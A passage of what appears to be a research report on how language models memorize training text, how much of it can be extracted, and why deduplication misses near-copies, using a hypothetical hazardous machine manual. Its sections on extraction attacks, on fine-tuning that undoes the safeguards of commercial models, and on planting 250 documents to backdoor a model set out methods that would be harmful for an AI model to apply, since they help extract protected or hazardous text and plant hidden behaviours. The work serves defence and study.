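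Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated random sampling on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With no limit on the number of random attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Some of that increase could have come from lucky predictions, so they also tested the smaller model on emails it had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others each had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced, so most of the increase came from memorization.

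When users get only a few attempts, the greedy test overstates how much they can extract. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with an even chance of extraction reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 random attempts per email. A company can therefore gain some protection by limiting how often people query its model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce such a limit because anyone can run the model on their own computer.

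In a test on phone numbers that recur in the Pile, the gap between the extraction rate with greedy decoding and the rate with repeated sampling grew with the number of copies. If that holds for other text, the curves in the previous section understate how much a frequency limit helps, at least against an attacker who makes many attempts. Greedy results can also mislead in comparisons between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate with repeated sampling at every number of attempts. A developer who compares a deduplicated model with an ordinary one should measure both rates.

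### Counting near misses

Repeated sampling still requires an exact match. Including near matches is much harder because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in just two tokens. One could count near matches in sampled outputs, but a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

*Decoding-constrained beam search*, which Cooper and colleagues published in March 2026, takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. At each step, it extends 20 partial continuations with each of their 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within five token edits of the true text. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of such close variants, since the search may have dropped some of them. The method suits memorized text because nearly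 all the probability lies on a few similar continuations.

These are the shares of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that the method and its simpler alternatives extracted from OLMo 2 32B:

| What counts as a match | Single greedy output | At least a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to 5 token edits in 50 | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The loosest measure finds about four times as much as the standard one. Guesses do not explain the increase, because rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training. In Llama 2 70B, the near-verbatim search found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that exact matching had missed, and for 1,289 of these the probability of generating the exact text was zero. The differences from the original were typically a space beside a dash or a variant spelling.

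The higher rate measures memorized wording better than the exact-match rate does, but neither measures how often the settings are right. Because the higher rate allows five edits, an output that reproduced the Corvane manual with all three settings wrong would still count as extracted.

### Books in open-weight models

An average over random passages can hide a document that a model has memorized from beginning to end. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 individual books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, starting a new passage every ten characters. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. For each of 14 models, they measured how much of each book lay in passages that the model would reproduce exactly at least once in 1,000 attempts.

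Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the novel, one attempt in two would succeed. Given the novel's first few words and then only the chapter headings, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. Every model tested on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* could reproduce less than 0.4% of it. For most of the 200 books, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 2% of the text.

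The books that the larger models had memorized were generally popular ones. This fits the evidence that repetition in training data increases memorization, since pirated editions, quotations, reviews and study guides repeat the text of a famous novel many times. But nobody has counted the copies in Llama's training data, and popularity cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B could reproduce 6% and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model 4%. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more of a book than older ones of similar size. Developers' training choices evidently make a large difference, although these figures cannot show which choices matter.

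Some passages almost certainly entered the training data as quotations. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were well-known quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The seven largest models had two memorized passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in common, both containing lines that many websites quote. Deleting extra copies of either book would have left those quotations in place. Similarly, if a developer removed a hazardous manual but kept forum posts that quote its settings, those settings would remain in the training data.

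Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of the preceding text, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800 tokens.

Later work estimates an upper limit on how much memorized text a person could extract. Cooper and colleagues compared books from Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, which the model could not have memorized. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% counting near misses. At their strictest threshold, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

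Under the repeated-sampling formula, at the price above, reducing *q* from one in a hundred to one in a thousand adds only about 27 cents to an attacker's costs. Reducing it to one in a trillion makes the passage practically unobtainable by sampling, even though the model still holds a trace of it.

### Commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report tests of four such chatbots, all since superseded, from August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama had memorized them, and gave each model only a sentence or two from the beginning of each book. To exclude coincidental matches, they counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words.

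Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* are under copyright in the United States, while *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are in the public domain. For the Harry Potter novel, the figures were 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these numbers. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked, but the model may still contain the later chapters.

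Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models failed at the first step on Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, as they did on a novel published after their training ended.

### Further training can bring text back

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that further training can uncover memorized text that chat training had hidden. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on published fiction and then tested them on other books. Before this training, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of any test book. Afterwards, the longest exact passages exceeded 460 words, including passages by authors whose work was not in the new training data.

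The paper's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that it counts any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt, so a typical book is compared with about 100 times its length in generated text. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts and often contained phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues removed overlaps of five words or more and report that comparisons with unrelated books gave much lower scores. Neither step rules out that a good writer with a detailed summary would produce many of the same short phrases. Testing the models on a summary of a book published after their training would be a better control.

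The paper's breakdown gives a more cautious estimate. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, the average score was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or just under 3% of the text, were in runs of more than 50 words. The share was far higher for a few books. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of that length.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction and that further training can bring out memorized text, as an earlier experiment with ChatGPT and *New York Times* articles showed. Liu and colleagues also found that training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect as training on recent fiction, whereas training on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. Woolf's novels contain no text from *The Handmaid's Tale*, the book they tested, so the models must have already memorized the passages.

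This strengthens the case for limiting training data, because further training can remove an open-weight model's safeguards but cannot recover a passage the model never stored. A frequency limit has this advantage only if it keeps the model from storing the passage. If it only lowers *q* until a developer's tests find nothing, further training could raise *q* again. No study covered here compares how much text further training recovers from models trained with and without deduplication.

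### From famous books to obscure procedures

Famous novels are close to a worst case because web pages and pirated editions repeat them more often than they are likely to repeat an obscure technical procedure. Such a procedure is probably more like *Sandman Slim* or *The Duchess War*, which the models could barely reproduce or did not reproduce at all. On this evidence, a large model is unlikely to reproduce a page that appears on only a few websites. The risk is higher for procedures that enthusiasts have copied from forum to forum, and a frequency limit would help most with those.

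The tests also give the model the exact text that comes before a passage, which an attacker may not have. Nasr and colleagues compared this method with extraction from random prompts in GPT-Neo 6B. Of 5,010 passages that the model completed from their true openings, only 1,799 also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts, and few attackers could generate or search that much output. The result for *Beloved* with 800 tokens of context is even further from a realistic attack on the Corvane procedure, because the procedure is only 100 tokens long and a person who already has the 800 tokens around it probably has the manual.

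An attacker who lacks the opening of a passage may still be able to extract it another way. Random prompts produced another 618 passages that GPT-Neo had failed to complete from their openings. After further training by Liu and colleagues, models recited long passages when given descriptions of the content. The recited passages were mostly from famous books, so it is unclear whether a description would also extract a text that appears only two or three times in the training data.

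An attacker must also recognize the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues could do this because they had the books to compare with the output. Hayes and colleagues note that a thief can check a guessed card number, so one success in many attempts is enough. Someone with 3,000 versions of a maintenance procedure, a few of them correct, would need either the machine to test them on or a mechanic's judgement to choose among them. Safety researchers worry most about people with little technical training, who are the least able to do this.

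However, all these tests check for matching wording, so they may miss a model that has kept only the content. GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones* on Ahmed and colleagues' measure, but its output retold the opening scene in sentences that are not in the book, with the right characters and a pale figure stepping out of the trees. A reworded Corvane procedure would also score zero, even if every setting were correct.

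## Experiments that insert text a known number of times

Heavily copied text is often simple and has many near-copies, so counts from an existing corpus cannot isolate the effect of frequency. An experimenter can isolate it by assigning the counts at random. Suppose someone writes 600 manuals for imaginary label presses, each with arbitrary settings, and randomly sorts them into groups. A hundred manuals go into the training data once, another hundred go in four times, and so on, and one group is left out. On average, the manuals in each group are equally long and equally hard to predict. If the model recalls the four-copy manuals more often than the one-copy manuals, by more than chance would explain, the extra copies are the cause. The omitted group shows how often the model guesses a setting correctly.

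The method fails if the texts overlap. Wei and colleagues found this with ELLie, a set of questions about sentences with missing words. Many of the questions share a first sentence, and the random selection had put some of these in the training data while leaving out others with the same first sentence. Models trained without any insertions got almost no ELLie questions right, but models trained with insertions got more than half of the left-out questions right, so those questions could not serve as a baseline.

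### The Hubble models

Hubble, which Wei and colleagues released in October 2025, has eight core models. They cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without insertions. The smaller corpus is the first part of the larger one. Both consist of web text that its compilers had already deduplicated. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with their planned insertions.

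The inserted texts include biographies, chat logs, test questions, and passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and placed every copy whole between two ordinary documents. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Three extra 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on only one category of insertion, behaved like the model trained on all of them, so the insertions barely interfered with one another.

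Diluting the inserted text with more training data reduced memorization on nearly every test. For a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion. Larger models memorized more, as the table shows for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a model's loss is lower on a randomly chosen inserted text than on a randomly chosen omitted one. A model with no memory of the insertions would score about 0.5, and a score of 1 means that loss perfectly separates inserted texts from omitted ones.

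| Copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With four or more copies, the larger model scores about as high as the smaller one with four times as many. For example, it scores 0.732 with 16 copies of a book passage, and the smaller model scores 0.730 with 64. The scores for a single copy are too close to 0.5 to mean much, because an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on none of these texts scored between 0.486 and 0.545 on the same comparisons by chance.

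In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books equally often. The smaller models memorized both kinds about equally well, and the larger models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Fame therefore seems to have little effect on memorization when the number of copies is fixed, which supports the view that Llama can reproduce *Harry Potter* mainly because its training data repeated the text.

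### Early and late copies

Six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, had text inserted during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than it did when the same copies were spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved during training, recall rose while copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then faded.

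The advantage of the last quarter probably has more than one cause. The model has less time to forget, and it may also be better at memorizing by then. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* inserted the same new sequences at early and late checkpoints of Pythia models and found that later checkpoints memorized longer stretches from the same number of exposures.

Eichin and colleagues found that much of the memorization in Pythia happens early in training. This is compatible with the Hubble results if the early passages keep recurring, since the Hubble models forgot text only after its copies stopped appearing. The results of Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, are harder to reconcile with Hubble. They inserted test questions into the training data of small models and found the strongest effect for questions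 repeated throughout training, rather than for those that came at the end. They agree with the Hubble team that models can forget text that appears only early.

The advice to place sensitive text early in training has limited use for hazardous procedures, because a developer who can identify the procedures to move them could delete them instead. "Forgotten" also means only that these tests detected no memory of the text, so latent memories like those Duan and colleagues found could remain.

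### What the attacker already knows

Hubble's invented biographies resemble a technical procedure in that they contain arbitrary details. Each gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier, always in the same order. An attacker who has all but one of these details can guess the missing one by choosing, from ten candidates, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, this succeeded nearly 100% of the time with only 16 copies of a biography in the training data.

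The attacker succeeded far less often when they knew only the person's name. For example, the model could pick the random identifier out of a list, and could write it when given the whole preceding biography, but it wrote a generic sentence when given only the name. The exception was email addresses, which the model could often produce from much less context.

For the Corvane press, the first attacker has the manual with the belt tension torn out, and the second has only the machine's name. Sixteen copies could be far too many to protect against the first attacker but still give some protection against the second. The near-100% figure overstates the attacker's ability, since picking from ten options is easier than producing a number unaided, and a blind guess is right one time in ten. However, Wei and colleagues stress that their tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorized,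 and models they trained on reworded biographies also revealed personal details.

### Four copies, several verdicts

Whether four copies are safe depends on how memorization is tested. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on that passage by a statistically significant amount when the model was trained on 100 billion tokens. When the researchers gave the same model the first 50 tokens of a passage and asked for the next 100, four copies made no detectable difference, and exact recitation began to rise only at 16 copies.

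Other tests are even more sensitive. When the researchers inserted one of two sentences with the same meaning, models began to favour the inserted version at about four copies. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question with its answer raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format, because accuracy also rose slightly on PopQA questions the researchers had left out.

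A developer who tests only for recitation would conclude that four copies of a manual are harmless. PopQA is a better guide to hazardous details because its answers, like a belt tension setting, are only a few tokens long. A lower loss means the text left some trace in the model, but not necessarily that anyone could recover a setting from it.

### Number of copies or share of the corpus

Wei and colleagues base their advice to dilute on a text's share of the corpus. If share alone mattered, a model would memorize 16 copies in 100 billion tokens as well as 80 copies in 500 billion:

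16 / 100 = 80 / 500 = 0.16 copies per billion tokens.

Hubble doesn't settle whether it does, because the closest it came to 80 copies was 64, or 0.128 per billion tokens. With 64 copies in the larger corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model separated the inserted biographies perfectly from the omitted ones. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the best-informed attack on biographies succeeded almost every time. These results come from different tests and are at or near their maximum, so they can't show whether the memories are equally strong. The data support the weaker claim that 16 copies in 500 billion tokens are memorized less strongly than 16 copies in 100 billion.

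A simplified calculation shows what equality would require. Suppose each copy adds one unit of memory strength, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated strength survives until the next copy arrives. After *n* evenly spaced copies, the strength is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

In both corpora a copy arrives every 6.25 billion tokens, so *r*, the fraction of strength that survives each gap, is the same. If half survives, 16 copies and 80 copies both give a strength of 2.0, and only the copies' share of the corpus matters. If 99% survives, 16 copies give 14.9 and 80 give 55.2, so the 80 copies are much more dangerous. Putting 16 copies in the larger corpus makes the gaps five times as long. This lowers their strength from 2.0 to 1.0 if half survives each 6.25 billion tokens, but only from 14.9 to 11.3 if 99% does. Dilution therefore works well only for text that a model forgets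 quickly.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model was almost the same regardless of corpus size. *Poisoning* means planting documents in the training data to give a model a hidden unwanted behaviour. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for efficient training. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

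The results differ from Hubble's partly because Souly and colleagues enlarged their models along with their data, whereas the dilution comparison keeps model size fixed. Larger models memorize from fewer copies, which can cancel the effect of the extra text. Bordt and colleagues measured both cases. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of a test question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the training run was twice the guideline length, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the guideline length. When they enlarged the model and the data together, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the gain from four copies rose from 5.9 points to 15.6, even though the copies' share of the data fell to about a thirteenth of what it had been.

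Growth in model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data and got similar results. Their counts of planted documents may have been too high to reveal dilution. At Hubble's highest level, 256 copies, even the smaller model trained on the larger corpus perfectly separated the inserted biographies from the omitted ones. Likewise, all of Souly and colleagues' models with 250 planted documents ended far past the threshold for a successful attack. Corpus size might matter at some count between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested none in that range.

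Another difference is that the planted documents all taught one behaviour, in many different contexts, while a manual contains several unrelated facts that the model has to store separately. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour, which is consistent with the forgetting seen in Hubble.

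Hazardous settings are more like Hubble's biographies than like a planted behaviour, so diluting them with other data probably reduces memorization somewhat. Developers can't rely on this, though, because those who gather more data usually train a larger model on it. Deleting copies is safer because it lowers both their number and their share of the training data.

### New text in partly trained models

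Training a model from scratch for each experiment is expensive. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* instead continues training two copies of a saved Pythia checkpoint on almost identical data. One copy also receives new sequences at set intervals, and the other is the control. The sequences come from web pages published after Pythia's training data ended, and none shares more than 50 characters in a row with that data.

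To test a single exposure, the researchers inserted each sequence once and then looked for the longest continuation the model could produce correctly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained in batches of 128 sequences, the longest correct continuation averaged 12 tokens at its peak, 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. For sequences with shuffled tokens, it was about 5. Correct continuations were shorter with larger batches, and Pythia's real training used batches of 1,024, so one exposure in ordinary training should cause less memorization.

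Twelve tokens are far too few to count as verbatim memorization by the usual 50-token test, but an instruction such as "set the belt tension to 38 newtons" takes fewer than twelve. The result does not prove that one exposure is enough for a model to store a setting, because the model may have predicted some of the twelve tokens rather than memorized them. In another of the paper's experiments, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the supposedly memorized tokens. The shuffled sequences, which leave little to predict, are a better guide to how models memorize arbitrary numbers.

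A 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized longer stretches of text after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

The training format can also change the shape of the curve. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. One model was trained on text in the normal order, while the other often had to fill in a missing middle using the text on both sides, a common training method for models that write code. The researchers counted a 32-token stretch as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts.

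Only about 1% of the stretches were extractable from the normally trained model, and few of those came from excerpts with low copy counts. Each additional copy increased extraction by less than the one before. In the fill-in-the-middle model, extraction was rarer overall but grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and at 128 copies it was more common than in the normally trained model. Each copy had a different gap, so the same excerpt appeared in many arrangements. A cap based on one model's results could therefore be too loose or needlessly strict for a model trained the other way.

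### Repeated details in fine-tuning

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of specialized text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) reported how often private details must appear in that collection before someone can extract them. The researchers added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to about 75,000 ordinary examples, including each one 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text before a detail and checked whether its answer contained the detail. The table shows the percentage of details recovered.

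| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 46.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

A limit of ten copies would have protected nearly every detail in two of these models but left most of them exposed in the other two. Three of the four have about a billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference. Each group in the table contains different details, which could have produced the trend. To check this, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 details at each number of copies. Recovery still rose, from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty.

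Training settings mattered even more than the choice of model. A separate set of runs used the settings that gave each model its best performance on ordinary tasks. In these runs, Gemma 3 revealed 93.6% of the details inserted ten times, up from 1.1% with the other settings, and 29.8% of those inserted once.

These counts do not apply directly to pretraining. The runs in the table could make up to three passes over the data, so five copies can mean 15 exposures. The added details also made up about a tenth of the training examples, a far larger share than any manual would have in a web corpus. The models had also been trained to complete these details in the same format that the attack used.

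As an alternative to limiting copies, Noor and colleagues also tested *differentially private* training, which caps each example's influence on the model's parameters and adds random noise. They recovered nothing from any model trained this way, even at 50 copies. However, some models performed much worse. Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference, for example, fell from 79% to 47%.

### Choosing a cap

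A developer could use the same kind of random assignment to choose a cap for hazardous procedures without handling any. The developer would first write several thousand harmless manuals like the Corvane one, with randomly chosen settings, and confirm that the corpus contains nothing similar. They would then randomly assign each manual a count of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or more, insert that many copies, and train a model with the planned data and training settings. Some manuals should go only into the last part of training, where copies increase memorization the most.

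Next, the developer asks the model for each setting using two prompts, the preceding text and the machine's name alone, and samples many answers. The developer should do this before chat training, which can hide what a model has stored. Noor and colleagues found that loss only weakly predicted which details they could extract, so it is a useful early warning but can't replace these questions. The cap is the highest count at which the model does no better than on the omitted manuals, within a margin the developer set beforehand.

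The groups have to be large, because even if the model reveals none of *n* manuals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 manuals, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The result is a limit on exposures, the number of times the model sees the text during training, which can exceed the number of copies in the dataset. If the model reveals nothing up to 8 exposures, a run with four passes over the data can include at most two copies, or one if the text appears in technical manuals that are upsampled twofold.

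A test on a small model is practical. Wei and colleagues needed about 1,130 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 to train the 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the computing time per experiment by running many insertion experiments inside one training run. A developer could add the manuals to the full-size model's own run, but would get the answer only after that model had trained on the real procedures.

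So the developer has to choose the cap using a smaller model, and it will probably be too loose for the larger one. In Hubble, the 8-billion-parameter model needed only about a quarter as many copies as the 1-billion-parameter model to reach the same score, so a cap of 16 on the small model corresponds to about 4 on the large one. If the same ratio held for another sevenfold increase in size, the cap would be a single copy at about 57 billion parameters, and the developer would have to delete the procedure from the training data of anything larger. This extrapolates from two model sizes, and larger models usually train on more data, which might offset some of the effect of size. The results of Bordt and colleagues suggest that more data would not offset all of it, since four copies had more effect in their 1.6-billion-parameter model than in their smallest one, even though the larger model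 trained on 13 times as much data.

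## Near-duplicates that deduplication misses

A cap on copies works only if the developer finds them. Even a pipeline that combines hashing, MinHash and a suffix array, like the one in *Olmo 3*, can miss variants that arise from ordinary copying on the web.

Suppose the Corvane procedure starts on the manufacturer's website. A forum user pastes it into a long post about label printing. A parts dealer turns it into a numbered list. A hobbyist retypes it, writing "wait until the rollers stop" and "38 N". A year later, a web crawler saves the manufacturer's page again, now with a new date in the footer. The corpus then holds five versions, all with the same three settings.

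No two of the five documents are identical, so hashing removes none of them. MinHash misses the forum post because most of it is about other things. The suffix array misses the list and the hobbyist's version because the changes break the shared text into short runs. MinHash would detect the second crawl of the manufacturer's page if the program compared it with the first, but a developer who processes the corpus in parts may have put the two crawls in different parts.

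### Quotations inside longer pages

MinHash applies several hash functions to a document's 5-grams and keeps the smallest hash from each function. For each function, two documents have the same smallest hash with probability *s*, their Jaccard index, which is the fraction of their distinct 5-grams that occur in both. This is because each of those distinct 5-grams is equally likely to have the smallest hash. Deduplication then divides each document's smallest hashes into *b* bands of *r* hashes, and two documents match if they have the same hashes throughout at least one band.

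- All *r* hashes in one band agree with probability sʳ.
- That band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ.
- All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

This gives

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 hashes to build FineWeb, a public web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. For two documents that are 75% similar, the chance of a match is

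1 − (1 − 0.75⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.77.

It drops to 56% at a similarity of 0.70 and rises to 98.8% at 0.85.

Now take two 1,000-word pages that quote the same 200-word procedure and have nothing else in common. Each page has 996 5-grams, and 196 of them occur in both, so

s = 196 / (996 + 996 − 196) ≈ 0.11.

The chance of a match is then about 3 in 10 million. If a thousand such pages quoted the procedure, there would be 499,500 pairs to compare, but the expected number of matches would be only 0.14. Two pages of equal length have an even chance of matching when they share about 81% of their text.

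Using more hashes makes quotations even harder to find. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses the same 450 bands of 20 hashes as Lee and colleagues. This gives a sharper cut-off, with 76% of pairs matching at a similarity of 0.75 and 99.4% at 0.80. The chance of matching the two pages with the quoted procedure falls to about 3 in 10¹⁷.

Repeated passages remain common after deduplication. For *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran MinHash over an entire corpus and then counted repeated sentences, ignoring differences in numbers. Sentences that occurred only once made up 42.9% of the remaining text, and sentences that occurred two to four times made up another 23.9%. In the samples they read, the most frequent repeats were mostly boilerplate, while the rarer ones included ordinary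 paragraphs, quotations and reposted material. A procedure copied across a few forums would be among the rarer repeats.

### Copies in different parts of the corpus

Matching every document against every other takes a lot of storage. *LSHBloom* (2024) estimates that ordinary MinHash would need 555 terabytes of disk space for 100 billion documents, so developers often process a corpus in parts. OLMo 3's developers used 32 parts for MinHash and 56 for the suffix array.

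Suppose copies fall into *N* parts at random and the program keeps one copy in each part that has any. If the corpus contains *C* copies, a given part has none with probability (1 − 1/N)ᶜ, so the expected number left is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ᶜ].

Wang and colleagues analyse a harsher rule, in which the program deletes every copy in a part that has two or more. A copy then survives only if it is alone in its part, and the expected number left is

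C × (1 − 1/N)ᶜ⁻¹.

The table applies the two rules to the numbers of parts used for OLMo 3.

| Copies in the corpus | Left if one copy per part survives (32 parts) | Left if only lone copies survive (56 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | about 0 |

Either rule removes most copies of a cookie notice, but only one or two copies of a procedure that appears ten times. A developer who believed that deduplication had left one copy of the procedure would actually have eight or nine.

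Deduplication can miss more copies when the corpus is divided by date than when it is divided at random. FineWeb consists of 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically saves copies of websites, and Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately. A page that stayed online throughout could appear in every snapshot, and the program would never compare these copies. Training on only a sample of the corpus reduces the number of copies. In the worst case that Penedo and colleagues simulated, with 100 identical snapshots totalling 20 trillion tokens, a sample of 1 trillion tokens would include each document about five times on average.

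Penedo and colleagues had 20 trillion tokens left when they deduplicated the snapshots separately, and 4 trillion when they deduplicated them together. Wang and colleagues later ran MinHash over all of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the same source, and reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. Their similarity threshold was slightly lower, which may account for some of the reduction.

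More computing can close these gaps. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes running MinHash on every pair of parts, which would take 496 runs for 32 parts. *LSHBloom* proposes a compressed index that would need 32 terabytes instead of 555. However, Penedo and colleagues deliberately left the snapshots separate because models trained on the globally deduplicated corpus performed worse.

### Small edits and the 50-token rule

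A suffix array can find a quotation inside a longer page, but only if the identical run is long enough. With the common 50-token minimum, a program misses the overlap between two versions of a 200-token procedure that differ only at tokens 40, 80, 120 and 160. Their longest identical run is 40 tokens, although 98% of the text is the same. Changing every fiftieth token is enough to prevent a match in a passage of any length.

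Deduplication that looks for matching runs of 50 tokens misses both copies of the Corvane procedure. The hobbyist's version has only two small edits, but they split the text into runs of about 20, 30 and 40 tokens. The dealer's numbered list changes no words, but the numbers between the steps interrupt every match before it reaches 50 tokens, since no sentence in the procedure is that long.

Some pipelines require even longer matches. The final stage for OLMo 3 looks for repeated sequences of 500 bytes. The Corvane procedure is only about 400 bytes long, so an exact copy would survive that stage if the text around it was different.

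### What a model learns from near-copies

These missed copies matter only if a model combines what it learns from slightly different versions. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested this in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) while working on *copyright traps*, which are invented passages that an author repeats on their own pages to check later whether a model trained on those pages. Deduplication removes exact repeats, so the researchers wanted to know whether a trap would still work if every copy was slightly different.

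The researchers generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted each passage into its own public-domain book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens replaced by plausible alternatives. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the 100 books for one pass and compared its loss on the original passages with its loss on 100 unseen passages, adjusting for how predictable each passage was. Like the Hubble scores, the resulting detection score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

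A single copy gave a score of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. With 4 of the 100 tokens changed in each near-copy, the score was 0.87, and with 32 changed it was 0.68. The near-copies therefore strengthened the model's memorization of the original, which appeared word for word only once in the training data.

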